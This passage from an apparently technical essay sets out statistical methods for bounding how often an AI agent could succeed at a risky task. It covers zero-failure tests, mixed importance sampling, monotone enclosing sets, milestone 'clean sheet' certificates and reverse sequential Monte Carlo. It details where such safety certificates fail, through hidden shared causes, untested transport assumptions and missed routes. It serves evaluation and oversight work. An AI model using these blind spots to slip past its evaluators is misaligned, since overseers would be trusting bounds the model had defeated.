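If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, because any larger p would produce such a record less than one time in 20. To bring the bound down to 1 in 10,000, n has to be at least

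ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0001) = 29,955.8,

so the evaluator needs 29,956 failures and no success. As a rule of thumb, n failures give a bound of 3/n. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call bounds of this kind classical and cite a paper from 1934.

The bound requires no theory of how success comes about, so it covers routes nobody has thought of as well as familiar ones, provided the tests sample attempts the way real use will. But it requires many attempts, about three million for a limit of 1 in a million and three billion for 1 in a billion. If an AI agent may use ten million tokens per attempt, 29,956 attempts could take about 300 billion tokens.

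A test that allows no successes also fails many systems that are under the limit. Allowing a few successes reduces this problem but takes more attempts. The table is for a limit of 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence.

| Successes allowed | Attempts needed | Systems at half the limit that pass | Systems at a tenth of the limit that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,956 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | about 47,400 | 31% | 92% |
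| 2 | about 63,000 | 39% | 97% |
| 5 | about 105,000 | 57% | 99.9% |

The evaluator has to choose a row before testing. If the evaluator instead restarts the count after every success and stops at 29,956 failures in a row, a system exactly at the limit will eventually pass, after about 190,000 attempts on average. The same thing happens if the developer makes a small fix after each success and the fixes don't work.

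Independence is easy to lose in tests of AI agents. Suppose an agent succeeds half of the time on 1% of the possible instructions and never on the rest. Its success rate over all instructions is 1 in 200, 50 times the limit. An evaluator who picks one set of instructions and repeats it 30,000 times has a 99% chance of seeing no success. The resulting bound is valid only for those instructions.

The bound also covers only a single attempt. To show that the chance of any success in B independent uses is at most 1%, the evaluator needs about 298 tests per use, all without a success, so a thousand uses require about 298,000 tests.

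### Adding ordinary draws to an importance sampler

An obvious compromise is to keep the importance sampler but take some of the draws from the original distribution. Say that each draw comes from the original distribution f with probability α, and from the changed distribution g otherwise. The weight is then

f(x) / [αf(x) + (1 − α)g(x)],

which can never exceed 1/α. In the two-tail example, with α = 0.1 and 10,000 draws, a draw below −3 adds about 0.001 to the estimate, where before it would have added more than 48,000. The ordinary draws cost little accuracy on the known route. They raise the relative error for the upper tail from 2.1% to at most about 2.3%.

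They also say little about unseen routes, however. Consider a route with probability q that g never reaches. Each draw lands on it with probability αq, so the chance that all n draws miss it is (1 − αq)ⁿ, or about exp(−αnq). This falls to 5% when

q = 3/(αn).

That is the same bound that αn direct trials with no success would give, so the other (1 − α)n draws do not tighten it. If g sometimes reaches the route, the real chance of missing it is lower, but an analyst who doesn't know the route exists can't use that to lower the bound.

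With 1,000 ordinary draws among the 10,000, the upper bound on the probability of an unseen route is 0.003, about 95 times the estimate for the upper tail. The lower tail has a probability of 0.00135, and 26% of such runs would still miss it. Showing that an unseen route adds no more than 1% to the estimate of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ would take about 9.5 million ordinary draws, or 95 million draws in all at α = 0.1.

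The formula applies to only one route at a time, and many unlikely routes can add up to more than 3/(αn). To bound the probability of the whole event, the analyst can treat the ordinary draws as a direct test and count every hit among them, whichever route it took. Mixing in ordinary draws therefore protects against missing something common with little extra computation, but it can't show that p is far below what direct simulation could establish.

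### Enclosing the event in a larger set

Knowledge about the event can replace many random draws. Suppose that a component fails under some combinations of heat and load, which are independent standard normal variables. The engineer knows that if the component survives one combination, it also survives every combination in which neither heat nor load is higher. It survives a test at heat 4 and load 2, and another at heat 2 and load 4. A failure then requires heat above 4, load above 4, or both above 2. The probability of meeting at least one of these conditions is 5.8 × 10⁻⁴, so the probability of failure can't be higher than that. If the component also survives heat 3 and load 3, the bound drops to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. Random testing would need about 24,700 trials without a failure to get a 95% bound as low as the one from these three tests.

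*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) turns this idea into a method for complicated simulators. The paper calls the assumption "orthogonal monotonicity", which means that making the inputs more extreme can never turn a failure into a safe outcome. The first stage runs the simulator at many sampled points and records which are safe. If a point is safe, so is the whole box between it and the origin, so the event must lie outside all of these boxes. The second stage uses importance sampling to estimate the probability of the region outside the boxes. That region has an explicit description, so an optimiser can find all of its dominating points, which it couldn't do for the event itself.

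The boxes leave a jagged boundary with too many dominating points for efficient sampling. So Arief and colleagues train a neural network to separate safe points from failures, then shift its threshold until everything it classifies as safe lies inside the boxes. This gives a smoother region that still encloses the event. The bound remains valid even if the network is badly trained, but it is looser.

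The result is still an estimate, since the second stage uses random draws. A proof shows that the chance of it falling more than a chosen fraction below the true probability p can be kept to a chosen small value, and that the number of draws required grows no faster than a power of ln(1/p).

The method thus counts unexplored territory as dangerous until a test shows otherwise, whereas ordinary importance sampling adds nothing for a region without draws.

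The paper's first experiment used the event for which single-distribution cross-entropy had found only one of two dominating points and underestimated the probability by about half. Splitting underestimated it by 30% to 40%. The first stage used draws from that same cross-entropy method, but the new upper bounds were still above the true value at every level of rarity tested. Using the boxes without the network also gave valid bounds, but they were up to 100 times looser.

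The second event, a point in five dimensions falling outside a ball, has infinitely many dominating points. The cross-entropy estimate was again too low, with a small reported error, even with 75 bell-shaped components, while the new bounds stayed above the true probability. In the third experiment, on a ten-step random walk, the bounds were at most 2.5 times the true probability. With 30,000 samples, their relative error was below 5%, compared with 15% for a million direct trials.

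The last experiment simulated a self-driving car following a human driver. The network reduced the number of dominating points from 5,644 to 42. Arief and colleagues say about 1,000 simulations, taking 400 seconds, are enough to assess whether the crash rate is below 10⁻⁸, compared with 3.7 months for direct simulation. But nobody knows the true crash rate, so this experiment can't confirm that the bound holds. The evidence for monotonicity is also thin. Arief and colleagues plotted crashes against five of the 15 inputs, two at a time, while holding the others constant. They describe the problem as close to monotone, but the guarantee requires it to be exactly monotone.

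If a pocket of failures lies inside one of the boxes, the method excludes it, and the upper bound can be too low without any warning. The method also requires a known input distribution without heavy tails, and some knowledge of which direction is dangerous for each input. If either direction could be dangerous, 15 inputs have 32,768 combinations of directions to explore. More inputs make a tight bound harder to get. One term in the paper's limit on how loose the bound can be shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d) for n samples and d inputs, so halving that term with 15 inputs takes about 33,000 times as many samples.

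Evaluators of AI systems already use an informal version of monotonicity when they infer that a system that fails on easy tasks will also fail on harder ones. But instructions to a language model have no natural order in which failure on one would guarantee failure on all the weaker ones.

### Failures at every milestone

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (October 2026) shows how much an evaluator can gain by testing a task in stages. A clean sheet is a record with no successes. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues take their example from the evaluation by Phuong and colleagues, in which two Gemini 1.0 models each failed ten out of ten tests at all four milestones of a task called "Implement paper".

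If the success rates at the milestones are p₁ to p₄, the chance that all 40 attempts fail is the product of the four terms (1 − pₖ)¹⁰. At 97.5% confidence, the evaluator can rule out every combination of rates that makes this chance less than 1 in 40. Among the remaining combinations, the product p₁p₂p₃p₄ is largest when all four rates are 8.8%. The chance of completing the task in one uninterrupted pass is therefore at most 0.088⁴, or about 6 in 100,000.

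The risk from repeated use depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. If every failure sends it back to the start, it needs four successes in a row. Among B attempts, each a try at one milestone, such a streak can end in B − 3 places, so the chance of completion is at most (B − 3) × 6/100,000. This bound stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts, and a computer-assisted proof that tracks the risk more exactly extends this to 185. If the agent keeps each milestone it has passed, it needs only four successes anywhere among its attempts, and the same record supports a bound below 1% for only ten attempts.

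With a restart after every failure, the clean record covers 166 tries at the whole task. Supporting that claim takes 40 short tests, whereas whole-task tests alone would require about 61,000 failures.

The next table shows how the number of covered attempts changes with the test. The restart column uses the simpler proof, which gives 169 rather than 185 in the first row.

| Milestones | Failures at each | Limit on the chance of completion | Attempts covered if failure restarts the task | Attempts covered if progress is kept |
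|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 1% | 169 | 10 |
| 4 | 5 | 1% | 15 | 6 |
| 4 | 20 | 1% | 2,427 | 19 |
| 4 | 40 | 1% | 37,061 | 37 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.1% | 19 | 6 |
| 3 | 10 | 1% | 8 | 4 |
| 6 | 10 | 1% | 222,455 | 31 |

An agent is closer to the last column if it can save files or if a person keeps its partial results. The number of milestones also matters a great deal. An evaluator who divides a task into six parts instead of four, and still sees only failures, can claim over a thousand times as many attempts in the restart case. Almost all of that increase comes from multiplying in two more small numbers, so the claim depends on whether that multiplication is justified.

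The multiplication requires that the agent can't skip a milestone or take another route, and tests of milestone estimates by Højmark and colleagues cast doubt on this. It also requires that the agent's chance of passing the next milestone never exceeds the rate measured for that milestone in testing, whatever has happened so far. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the link between testing and real use the "transport assumption" and stress that the tests don't check it. The assumption fails if evaluators prepare states that differ from those an agent reaches by itself, or if the agent learns from its earlier attempts.

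The product rule can also fail when the milestones share a hidden cause. In their example, a task has two milestones, and the agent keeps its progress. Before each campaign of attempts, chance decides whether all the attempts in it will succeed, with probability r, or all will fail. This could represent an agent that either does or doesn't start with a workable plan. An evaluator who tests each milestone in a fresh campaign finds a success rate of r at both, so the product rule gives r² for completing the task in two attempts, but the true chance is r. If r is 1%, the product rule gives 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100.

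The same cause would undermine the four-milestone record. Suppose each of the 40 tests is a fresh campaign and r is 8.8%. The chance of seeing no successes is then 1 in 40, so the evaluator can't rule this value out at 97.5% confidence. But the agent would have an 8.8% chance of completing the task in its first four attempts, when the certificate put the chance at no more than 1% over ten attempts, or even 185. The evaluator can't check the results for a shared cause either, because there are no successes to cluster.

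Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite Bishop and Povyakalo's work on software reliability, which implies that stage-by-stage tests gain nothing over whole-task tests if the stages may depend on one another in any way. They also warn that the main risk of their certificates is that people will present them as unconditional safety claims.

### Working backwards from successes

An analyst who already has a success can get an upper bound on p from an unbiased estimate of 1/p. The bound follows from Markov's inequality, just as a lower bound follows from an unbiased estimate of p.

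Suppose x is an exact sample of a success, meaning a random draw from the original distribution given that the event happens. Each outcome in the event then has probability f(x)/p. The analyst computes g(x)/f(x), the inverse of the usual weight. Summing over the event, its average is

Σ [f(x)/p] · [g(x)/f(x)] = G/p,

where G is the probability of the event under g. Since G is at most 1, the average is at most 1/p. By Markov's inequality, the ratio reaches 20/p in at most one run out of 20, so 20 divided by the ratio is a valid 95% upper bound on p.

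In the two-tail example, an exact success lies below −3 with a probability of 98%. The ratio for the sampler centred on 4 is then less than 3 × 10⁻⁹, and the upper bound is far above 1. A bound that large doesn't limit the probability, but the analyst would see from it at once that the sampler had missed something important. Ordinary sampling would produce an exact success after about 725 draws on average.

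The bound is often very loose when the calculation moves from one distribution to another in a single big step, so Grosse and colleagues use many small steps. Their forward calculation starts from a distribution that is easy to sample, moves through a series of intermediate distributions towards the target, and multiplies the weights from each step. Its result is typically too low. The reverse calculation starts from an exact sample of the target and makes the same moves in the opposite order, and its result is typically too high. The two results converge as the number of steps grows. Once they agree to within a factor of about 2.7, the true value is very unlikely to be far from either.

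*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) adapts this to text. The method generates several texts at once and copies the most promising, using learned functions that predict how well a partial text will turn out. The logarithm of the estimate is too low on average. The upper bound requires only one exact sample from the target, which the method includes among the texts and keeps through every round of copying. The logarithm of the estimate is then too high on average. Using more texts narrows the gap between the two bounds.

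That sample is hard to get. An expert's solution is a success, but it isn't a random draw from the model's own successes. Successes from another sampler carry the same risk, because that sampler may have missed a route to success. If the analyst in the two-tail example took successes only from the upper tail, the supposed upper limit from the reverse calculation would average 6.3 × 10⁻⁵, a factor of 22 below the true value. Grosse and colleagues give the same warning about approximate samples.

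When researchers simulate their own data, they can use the hidden cause that generated the data as the exact sample. But the simulation then determines which data they study, whereas a claim of inability concerns an event that the evaluator chose in advance and has probably never seen.

Zhao and colleagues also mention generating ordinary texts until one meets the condition. This gives an exact sample, but takes 1/p texts on average, or a billion if p is 10⁻⁹, and the number of texts generated already gives a rough estimate of p. Two-sided bounds are therefore most useful for testing a sampler on events common enough to produce a few real successes. Good results on those events give a rough idea of the accuracy elsewhere but no guarantee, as Grosse and colleagues say of their own simulated data.

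### What a report should disclose

A reader can't judge any of these bounds from one number and an error bar. The report should list every run, including those that returned zero, those the analyst discarded as outliers, and those from before the last change to the system. It should also give the stopping rule. Otherwise a reader can't tell whether 29,956 failures were all the attempts planned or only the last 29,956 of 190,000. For an AI agent, the list should include the instructions, tools and token limit for each attempt, since the bound covers only the conditions the evaluator sampled.

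The report should give a separate estimate and number of hits for each known route. In the two-tail example, the analyst would report about 5,000 hits above 4 and none below −3. The report should also list the parts of the original distribution that the sampler hardly visited, which in this example means everything below −0.75. A reader would learn more from these two additions than from the 2% error bar. If the estimate includes ordinary draws, the reader can use their number to bound what the analyst may have missed. If the bound depends on a structural assumption, such as monotonicity or a restart after every failure, the report should state that assumption next to the bound, along with any evidence for it.

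The analyst should report a second sampler's results even if they differ from the first's. Agreement alone is weak support because, in an observation Grosse and colleagues pass on, seemingly very different algorithms can give nearly the same value with high confidence and still be far from the truth. The analyst should therefore explain which routes each sampler could miss and why the other would probably find them.
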